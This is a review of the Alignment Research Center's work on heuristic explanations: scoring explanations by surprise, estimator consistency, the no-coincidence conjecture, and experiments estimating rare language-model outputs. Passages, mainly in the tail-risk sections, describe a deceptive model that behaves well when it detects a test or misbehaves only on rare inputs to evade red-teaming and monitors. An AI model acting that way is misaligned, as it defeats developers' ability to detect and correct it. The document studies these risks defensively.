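Between 2023 and early 2025, ARC looked for a formal way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The 2022 paper had described a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that turns arguments into a best guess, but it left open which estimators and arguments to trust. ARC published a way of scoring explanations in bits, a requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, and a conjecture that surprising facts about circuits always have short explanations.

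### Scoring explanations by surprise

The scoring method grew out of work on proofs. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, with support from ARC, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list. They then wrote several formal proofs, each giving a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy, while the shortest showed only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for the same length.

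In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024), Hilton took this as evidence that a short proof with a tight bound reflects real understanding. But he thought proofs would never work for large networks, because a proof's bound gets looser with every incidental interaction between parts that it has to allow for. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that estimated these interactions instead of bounding them, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the heuristic explanation, since its estimates lack the guarantee that a proof provides.

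Hilton's method, surprise accounting, replaces the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound with two quantities in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it works out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still is to someone who knows the explanation. The best explanation has the lowest sum of the two.

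Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight input bits feed a top half and a bottom half of seven gates each, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on every input.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
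| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely on each, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

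The next pattern is in the placement of the NOT gates. Wherever an input bit enters the circuit, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate. At all later points, either both halves have one or neither does. Corresponding signals in the two halves therefore tend to be opposite. Their correlation starts at −1 and halves at every layer because the explanation still treats the choice between AND and OR as random. At the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Noticing the pattern adds 15 bits to the total, one for each pair of matching positions. The higher chance of TRUE saves only slightly more than that, so the total hardly changes.

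But the NOT pattern makes the last observation valuable. That observation, which takes another 7 bits, is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. The bottom half is therefore exactly the negation of the top half. A statement joined by OR to its own negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

Hilton could tell that nobody would find a much better explanation, because he had built the circuit. He chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form, and joined the halves with an OR. This construction fixed 23 two-way choices, and the explanation had 23 bits. In general, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection used to produce the behavior, there is no reason to expect a better one.

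Under this method, a lookup table is a good enough explanation for a network that has simply memorized a list of facts, unless another explanation has a lower total.

The bit counts depend on which gates the circuit's designer could have chosen. Hilton assumed, without arguing for it, that the designer chose between AND and OR, so noticing an OR takes 1 bit. If the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates, it would take 4 bits. ARC acknowledged that this choice of reference class was arbitrary and was an obstacle to a formal definition, and said that it did not have a solution. For a large neural network, nobody has a natural list of what the designer might have chosen instead.

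Readers also pointed out that surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which selects the shortest description of a dataset. The two give different results here, since the shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always gives TRUE. That description does not explain why this particular circuit always gives TRUE.

ARC hoped to train an explanation alongside the network, using total surprise as the loss. But it was already considering other objectives for behaviors too rare to appear in samples, according to a comment under *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Surprise accounting remained a way to grade explanations. It was one of two tests that ARC proposed for explanations of AlgZoo, a later set of very small trained networks, according to the documentation of candle-mi, an open-source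 library for studying language models.

### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

Surprise accounting is a way to grade explanations, but it doesn't specify how an estimator should use several at once. ARC had worked on that question mostly in 2023, and published the results in October 2024 as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. In the paper, G(Y | Π) denotes the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π.

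Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Someone who has computed none of these roots should guess 4.5 for each digit, the average of 0 to 9, and therefore 90 for the sum. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty computations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

Nobody could have known in advance that the first computation would raise the estimate. If the estimator could have known, it should have raised its guess already. Ideal reasoners in probability theory have this property, and the authors wanted heuristic estimators to have it too. Their simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

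G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

An estimator given only the smaller set should predict that, on average, its estimate will stay the same once it is given the rest. For example, when it has only the first digit, its prediction of its own estimate after it gets the second digit is still 90.5.

A stronger condition, error orthogonality, also covers estimates of other quantities. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π, then for any X and Y

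G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. If that error tended to rise and fall with the estimate of X, one could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X. The condition requires that the estimator has already made every such improvement. It applies only when the estimate of Y used all the arguments being considered. Suppose the estimate of Y used no arguments and is therefore 90, while X is the first digit and its estimate is 4.5. An observer who knows that the digit is 5 expects an error of 0.5 in the estimate of Y, so the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 rather than 0.

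An estimator can easily satisfy iterated estimation without any general ability to weigh arguments. It can check whether it is being asked about its own future estimate and, if so, return its present one. The team did not know whether this trick still works for an estimator that must also satisfy linearity and respect proofs. The conditions are also awkward to use in a search. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code, so they don't directly show what the estimator should output for a simple sum or product.

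The authors therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average over many problems. Given a distribution D of quantities Y and some predictor X that is easy to compute, an estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

where E is the average over D. This means that adding any multiple of X to the estimate would increase its average squared error or leave it as it was. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, and its error is unrelated to its own value. But it is not c₁-accurate, because adding 2c₁ would make it perfect.

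One estimator with this property treats the estimate from each argument as a predictor and combines them by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error. The authors proved that adding a multiple of any estimate based on fewer of the arguments cannot improve the combined estimate, but the weights are difficult to compute.

They showed this on the product of n quantities that follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0. An estimator for circuits has to handle such products wherever a circuit multiplies. The average product is a sum over all the ways to divide the quantities into pairs. For four quantities with covariances σ,

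E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃

For twenty quantities the sum has 654,729,075 terms, but some parts of it take little computation. For example, pairing quantities only within groups of four gives five short sums whose product covers 243 terms. An argument can therefore be a partial sum that takes little computation, and the estimator has to merge two such sums.

How the estimator should merge two sums depends on how many terms they share. Suppose each contains m terms and they have k in common. Regression gives each sum a weight of m/(m + k), so the estimator adds the sums if they share nothing (weights of 1) and averages them if they are identical (weights of 1/2). This requires knowing k. The authors proved that computing k can be as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and they conjectured that no fast method of any kind merges such sums exactly.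 One can estimate k by sampling terms from one sum and checking whether the other contains them, but the time this takes can grow exponentially when the two sums are nearly the same.

A second test case, the permanent of a matrix, showed a different fault. The permanent adds up every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. One can estimate it from the row totals, from the column totals or from the total of all entries. Regression can merge these three estimates, but the result can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent is 0 and the merged estimate is slightly negative. A natural alternative multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the estimate from all entries. It is never negative for a matrix with no negative entries, but it is not accurate in the sense the authors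 had defined.

They concluded that accuracy was the wrong condition. Their most basic complaint was that someone has to choose the distribution D, and nothing in the problem determines the choice. They still believed that a good estimator should be unable to predict its errors, but had no formal version that satisfied them.

By the time the paper appeared, ARC had spent most of 2024 on activation modeling, in which the explanation is a layer-by-layer statistical model of the numbers inside a network. A simple version would fit a normal distribution to each layer. ARC expected to need far richer models and a loss that rewards both agreement between neighboring layers and success in explaining the behavior, but it did not have either yet.

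### Does every surprising fact have an explanation?

All of this work assumed that explanations exist. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had stated a similar assumption in a 2023 essay on why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove. Most mathematicians believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, though the reason need not be a proof.

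ARC formulated a precise version in 2023, and Neyman presented it in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

A circuit that shuffles its inputs at random is extremely unlikely to have P. With n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases is about a thousand. The chance of none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it, because every input ending in ten zeros produces an output ending in ten ones.

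The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π and then accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every C that has P, some π makes V accept, and its length is at most a fixed power of the size of C
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept

The advice serves as the explanation. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that do not have P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The expected number of bad cases is then one instead of 2ⁿ, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P, and if it cannot distinguish them from the rest, it must accept all circuits of this kind.

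Earlier versions of the conjecture had turned out too easy. In one, the property meant to be surprising was that a circuit always outputs 1. But many kinds of deep random circuits nearly always give the same output, so the property was not surprising, and V could have tried a few random inputs instead of using any advice. Before that, ARC had considered graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. ARC reported in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that the principle is true for these graphs but uninteresting, because they have too little room for different kinds of structure.

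If the second condition covered every circuit without P, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a circuit never outputs 1, there is a short proof of it. Take any ordinary circuit B and build a reversible one that carries an input x along with n further bits. It leaves those bits alone if B(x) = 1 and flips them all if B(x) = 0. The new circuit has P exactly when B never outputs 1. ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks NP and coNP are different. It considered 99% a much weaker requirement because V can reject typical random circuits for lacking visible structure, without having to decide the hard cases.

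ARC wanted a precise claim because researchers who disagreed about the informal one, that everything surprising has an explanation, could say little to persuade each other. In an introduction it added to *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum, ARC said that its belief in its whole agenda rested at least partly on the conjecture. If the conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. ARC also acknowledged that the exact statement could be true or false for an uninteresting technical reason, and thought such a reason was more likely to make it true than false.

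Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could refute the conjecture. One commenter noted that a counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits that have P but lack short advice, and that a proof that they all have P could itself serve as the advice. ARC answered that someone might still prove that every V fails on some circuit, without identifying the circuit. Proving the conjecture may also be impossible. ARC suspected that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because they cannot rule out that some circuit has P by luck.

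Neyman had discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science and reported that many in the field think it is false. Another commenter argued that most true statements about simple programs are true for no reason, and that mathematicians notice explanations because they study the statements that have them. Hilton replied that the principle allows for ordinary luck. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases, and about ten of them will have a 1%-probability feature by chance, which needs no explanation. P is so improbable that chance should not produce it in any circuit. ARC's only experimental support came from small reversible circuits that had P for obvious reasons. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which have much more room for hidden structure.

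*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. Some readers asked what reversible circuits had to do with neural networks. One response, in October 2025, was a proposal to use wide networks with random weights. A no-coincidence conjecture needs random objects whose outputs behave almost like independent draws, because otherwise nobody can calculate how surprising a pattern is. Under natural settings, wide random networks have this property exactly when their activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, is not a straight line and averages to 0 over a standard normal input. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted.

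This brings the conjecture closer to the systems ARC cares about, but a random network is very different from a trained one. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published proof or refutation of either version. ARC had stopped working directly on the conjecture before publishing it.

### Matolcsi on why explanations may be out of reach

In April 2025 Matolcsi argued that finding explanations for real networks would be even harder than defining them. He found the no-coincidence principle dubious but not absurd. His colleagues had found a fairly simple argument for nearly every famous theorem or conjecture they examined. The Hadamard conjecture was a worrying exception. It states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size, containing only 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians strongly expect it to be true, but ARC could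 not find a simple reason why. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

Matolcsi worried more about what he called empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data does. The full reason lies in American political history, which is not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this pattern as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it is worthless for finding deception. Matolcsi knew of no principle for deciding which regularities can be left unexplained.

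At the time, ARC planned to use a loss function to guide the search for explanations. The search would have limited compute and would use it first on whatever was important and easy to explain. Matolcsi gave an example of how this could go wrong. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would score better than one that listed them separately. A search that rewarded such improvements might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the part of the network involved in planning to deceive people.

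Matolcsi doubted that the obvious remedy, explaining only as much as the model itself knows, has a clear meaning. ARC was then studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes no sense to ask what such a network understands. The remedy also fits badly with ARC's aim of explaining what a model really does. If a model solves problems by running Python code, it succeeds partly because Python works, whatever the model believes about it.

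Explanations that refer to goals raised a related problem. People expect a shop to have food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. They don't need to know how the food got there. Any short explanation of a world full of agents will contain steps like this. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very capable" explains a faked picture and a real diamond equally well.

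Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, while he understood that his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. But he thought a strong team pursuing an ambitious plan might well find a useful technique along the way, as interpretability researchers had when they developed sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into simpler features. He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then begin to hope that the method could extend to realistic models.

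One defender of the agenda replied that gradient descent already solves the problem of what to explain. By reducing its loss, a language model learns to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to use something more general to derive that pears fall, without anyone telling it which to do. A well-designed loss for explanations might likewise treat as basic only what the model itself had to learn as basic. Deception would then need an explanation, because a deceptive model works out that it should deceive. Matolcsi was not persuaded. He argued that training finds models that predict well, some of which may be schemers, but an explanation has to uncover the scheming even when doing so improves no prediction. He could not see what would make the search for explanations do that.

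An ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the question by explaining networks that perform purely mathematical tasks. After more discussion, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The researcher still thought these regularities would be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

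Christiano went further in 2026, writing that ARC now intended to explain everything in a system that only computes. ARC had once been willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess program. Now it wanted to deduce from the program how much losing a queen lowers its chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would allow brute facts only about data from the outside world, and would prefer simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt the latter as a basic fact about the data.

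He also dropped the idea of rationing effort among questions. A model with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, and an estimator would use it to answer typical questions about the model, spending more time on the unstructured details. The estimator might need extra advice to answer a very specific question. This removes Matolcsi's problem of choosing what to explain inside the network, but it requires explaining all of it. Christiano accepted that the plan had become more ambitious and that the difficulty had moved to its earlier steps. He thought the new claims were at least easier to prove wrong. The part about outside data remained undeveloped, and in mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center still listed a way to handle real-world inputs among its needs.

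### The missing standard

In its October 2024 summary of the work on unpredictable errors, ARC had said that it lacked the right list of formal properties for an estimator. It therefore had to judge case by case what a reasonable estimator would do, and reasonable people could disagree. If it had the list, it could use mathematics to find out whether any fast algorithm has all the properties. Linearity and respect for proofs had held up since 2022, but they did not rule out bad estimators. Neyman had found an algorithm for Boolean circuits that satisfies both, yet changes its estimates when someone adds an argument that contains no information.

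Neither property limited how far an estimate could be from the truth when no proof was available. ARC had no standard for when an estimate was good enough until it began comparing its estimates with random sampling. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the field, describes the resulting goal as making predictions about a network's outputs that are at least as accurate as estimates from samples.

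## Why did estimating very rare outputs become a goal, and what did the experiments find?

By autumn 2024, ARC's theory team had a second planned use for formal explanations, which it called low probability estimation. It wanted to estimate how often a model gives an output too rare to turn up in random samples. For a small model, researchers can find the true probability by brute force and compare it with the estimate. ARC had no such check for honest reports or unusual mechanisms.

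### A map of the research

In October 2024 Hilton published an overview of how ARC's projects fitted together. The overall aim is intent alignment, and its two subproblems are eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and alignment robustness. Alignment robustness, which a deceptively aligned model lacks, means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those in its training.

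ARC hoped to solve both problems with heuristic explanations, and Hilton described two applications. Low probability estimation would help with alignment robustness by letting developers choose models for which no explanation suggests even a hypothetical catastrophe. Telling mechanisms apart, mainly through anomaly detection, would help with ELK and could also help with robustness.

Hilton noted that in some places on the map every part has to succeed, while in others one is enough. He did not say which places are which, but his descriptions suggest that either application could contribute to alignment robustness without the other. They also suggest that both applications depend on explanations, and that ARC must do all three of the following to get them: define what an explanation is, find one efficiently, and be right that the behavior has one.

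One commenter objected that the map relied too heavily on this bottom layer. Heuristic arguments are a way to reason about statistical independence, and ARC had published nothing to show that a theory of independence could support everything above it. The commenter compared the map to Stephen Wolfram's belief that his ideas about cellular automata, simple grid worlds like the Game of Life, will describe all of physics.

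Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since the work on explanations began. He was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations over the stories that interpretability researchers tell about networks, and he considered independence assumptions a reasonable best guess. But he thought ARC had spent too much effort on specific formal properties for estimators, and he wanted it to do more work, such as low probability estimation, that did not depend on one form of explanation.

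### Why finding failures is not enough

Xu had made the case for this work a month earlier in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. He imagined an AI engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm, the kind of harm that must not happen even once. For inputs drawn from a distribution D, developers want to know

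P(C(M(x)) = 1)

The usual way to lower this probability is adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model until those inputs no longer cause one. When the red team finds a bad input, it still doesn't know how many remain, and if it finds none, it can't tell whether the rate is one in a billion or zero. Users may later try inputs the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than it did.

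A deceptive model may also behave well whenever an input looks like a test. Even if it cannot recognize tests, it can misbehave at random on such a small share of inputs that it will probably pass every test and still cause harm over a long deployment.

Xu proposed treating the red team as a process that generates inputs, and estimating the probability that it generates a catastrophic one, even if it never has. It might be possible to estimate this from the model's structure. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is too large in 20 directions at once, and each direction depends on a feature of the model that is active on one input in a hundred. Presuming that the features are independent gives an estimate of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without needing an example of a catastrophic input.

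The estimates would only need to be accurate enough for developers to tell a harmless model from a deceptive one. A harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by chance, while a deceptive one would occasionally mistake a test for a real situation. The same reasoning applies to the vault in ARC's first report. Even a skilled thief might fail to hide the tampering once in a trillion attempts, so developers could train the AI to lower the estimated rate of detectable tampering without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

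The plan also needs a detector for harmful actions. ARC's default was a weaker, trusted AI with more time to think, which could question the stronger one and run experiments. If the detector couldn't understand some harmful actions at all, a deceptive model could choose those. ARC hoped to make the detector more robust with mechanistic anomaly detection, the other application, so the plan partly depends on that work.

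A commenter pointed out that if the detector were a single run of a weaker model, developers could apply it to every action in deployment. Xu had assumed that this filtering would cost too much, or would be dangerous when there was no safe action to fall back on.

### Could anyone compute such an estimate?

Nobody expects a fast algorithm to estimate these probabilities accurately in every case. Xu used logical formulas to illustrate what might still be possible. One of his examples has five true-or-false variables and three clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight combinations of values for three of the variables. A random assignment therefore satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Presuming the clauses are independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 67%, for the whole formula. In fact, 20 of the 32 possible assignments satisfy it, or 62.5%.

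The same calculation is quick even for a formula far too large to check. It is right on average for formulas picked at random, but can be badly wrong for a formula picked because it was easy to satisfy. Training picks a network in a similar way, so treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate. But the information training used to pick the network must exist somewhere, so ARC hoped to start with an estimate for a random network and update it alongside training, using the same information and a similar amount of computation.

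Xu thought that activation modeling, ARC's main framework at the time, had two fundamental flaws. First, because it describes one layer at a time, it loses information about how earlier layers computed their outputs. Suppose the first layer outputs the input x and h(x), where h is a random-looking yes-or-no function, and the second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, but a statistical model that doesn't capture how h(x) depends on x treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

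Describing all the layers together could avoid this mistake, but it runs into the second flaw. If the description allows combinations of activity that no input can produce, it will wrongly imply that a network with internal consistency checks sometimes fails them, even if it always passes. If the description allows only combinations that real inputs produce, it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only when a catastrophic input exists. Determining whether one exists may be as hard as the search the method was supposed to avoid. Xu suggested that estimators might instead track summary statistics without tying them to any one distribution.

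### The test on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token as the output, and used the methods to estimate the probability that it would be a particular target token, such as "tree".

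The experiments used eight input distributions, each of which picks every token independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, and others produce random English words or fragments of Python. The most structured one follows the pattern "A for American R for Return" through the letters of ARCTHEORY, then ends with a random letter and the word "for".

To establish the truth, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. (For hexadecimal digits, the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used them all.)

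Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that budget, random sampling would miss even the most common targets about half the time, and would find the rarest in about one of every 15,000 attempts of this size. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and tried the other four only after settling the details. The results were similar on both sets of four.

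### Searching for rare inputs

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) is its new probability, each sampled input that produces the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

For example, a fair coin gives ten heads in a row with probability 1/1,024. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives ten in a row with probability of about 35%. Each of those runs gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.0028, so the corrected average is again 1/1,024.

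Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) finds a suitable distribution in steps:

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs.
2. For each position, use gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit.
3. Make the helpful tokens more likely at that position.
4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, compute a corrected estimate and update the scores.

After 256 batches, the method averages the estimates. It treats each position separately, so it can miss combinations. For example, a model might produce the target only when the last two tokens match.

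Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead. It takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose each replacement, then accepts or rejects it by a standard rule that makes the walk spend more time on inputs with a high target logit. The method discards the first third of the walk and corrects the remaining samples as before. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

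### Extrapolating from typical activity

The other two methods do not need to find an input that produces the target. The one closest to ARC's theory is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD):

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 numbers from which it computes its logits.
2. Rescale these numbers so that different directions in them are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest list of rescaled numbers, measured as a vector, that would make the target win, and note its direction.
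4. Split each recorded list into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of combinations in which the target wins.

Step 5 applies the presumption of independence, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The computer does not have to check each one, because for each b, the values of a that produce the target output form a single interval. It can sort the values of a once, then count how many fall inside each interval.

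If a and b contribute equally to the result, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples for an output with probability p, or roughly 32,000 for a probability of one in a billion. If a alone determines the result, QLD has no advantage over random sampling.

The fourth method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses that curve to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

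### The scores

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the ratio r of the true probability to the estimated one:

loss = r − ln r − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of 0 would have an infinite loss, so before scoring each method, the researchers adjusted its raw estimates with a formula of the form axᶜ + b, fitted to the known probabilities of the other targets. To represent random sampling, they used the single constant that gave the lowest loss.

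| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, with ITGIS leading on the one-layer model and MHIS on the others, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD beat random sampling on average, but by less as the models grew. Its reduction in loss fell from 32% with one layer to 18% with four, while that of MHIS rose from 38% to 44%. QLD's decline is a poor sign for an approach meant for much larger systems.

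The averages hide large differences between inputs, as the results for the four-layer model show.

| Inputs to the four-layer model | Best constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal digits | 2.48 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalized names from Python code | 2.49 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python code ending in a colon | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Python code starting with "if" | 2.65 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
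| Someone screaming in capitals | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| English words | 2.70 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish words | 2.64 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| "A for American" pattern | 2.50 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

The gap was widest on the "A for American" pattern, where the model can answer by repeating the word that followed the same letter earlier, so a rare output probably has a simple cause in the input that a search can find. QLD performed best in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, which was Spanish words on the one-layer model.

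The comparison put QLD at a disadvantage because it reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one. But when Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, it improved and then leveled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was the main problem, since more samples should eventually fix errors caused by an unequal split between a and b.

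### What the ranking meant

When a reader asked Matolcsi about the experiments, he called them a negative though not conclusive result for ARC's agenda, and the scores support his view. But QLD was a weak test of ARC's theory, because it models only the end of the network and makes one assumption about independence, without explaining how the earlier layers produced the values there.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, Hilton (2025) recalled that the team began by fitting a bell curve to the logits, but found that it described rare values badly. Splitting the logits in two was the useful part, so they kept that. He hoped for methods that would also use the intermediate layers.

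Wu and Hilton had two reasons to continue with such methods. The first was that searching for an input that produces the rare output must sometimes fail. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Importance sampling would not find an input that gives a chosen code, so it would estimate the probability as 0. Treating the code as random immediately gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

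The second reason was that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause a failure and training on them, which is adversarial training. An estimate based on activations doesn't require finding such an input, so it might help remove failures even when nobody can find an input that causes them.

Later work weakened the case for importance sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models and inputs, but left out the adjustment to the raw estimates because it depends on true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. Without it, importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest targets. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Importance sampling's lead in 2024 therefore came partly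 from this adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It starts with random activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If half survived each time, thirty rounds would reach a probability of about one in a billion.

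The choice of scoring rule can decide which method looks best. When overestimates and underestimates of the same size were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat it. The measurements of the true probabilities are also rough for the rarest targets. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the measured rate has a standard error of nearly half its value.

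All these tests use short random inputs and single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when its answers vary at random, which is a more realistic question. It also uses importance sampling, changing the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and then correcting the estimate for that change.

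### Matolcsi's objections

In May 2025 Matolcsi questioned what developers would do with these estimates. They might use them to predict how often a model will misbehave in deployment. Suppose an explanation shows that the model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Presuming that the properties are independent, the probability of a prompt having all three is about one in 125 billion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and this correlation exists in the outside world and not necessarily in the model.

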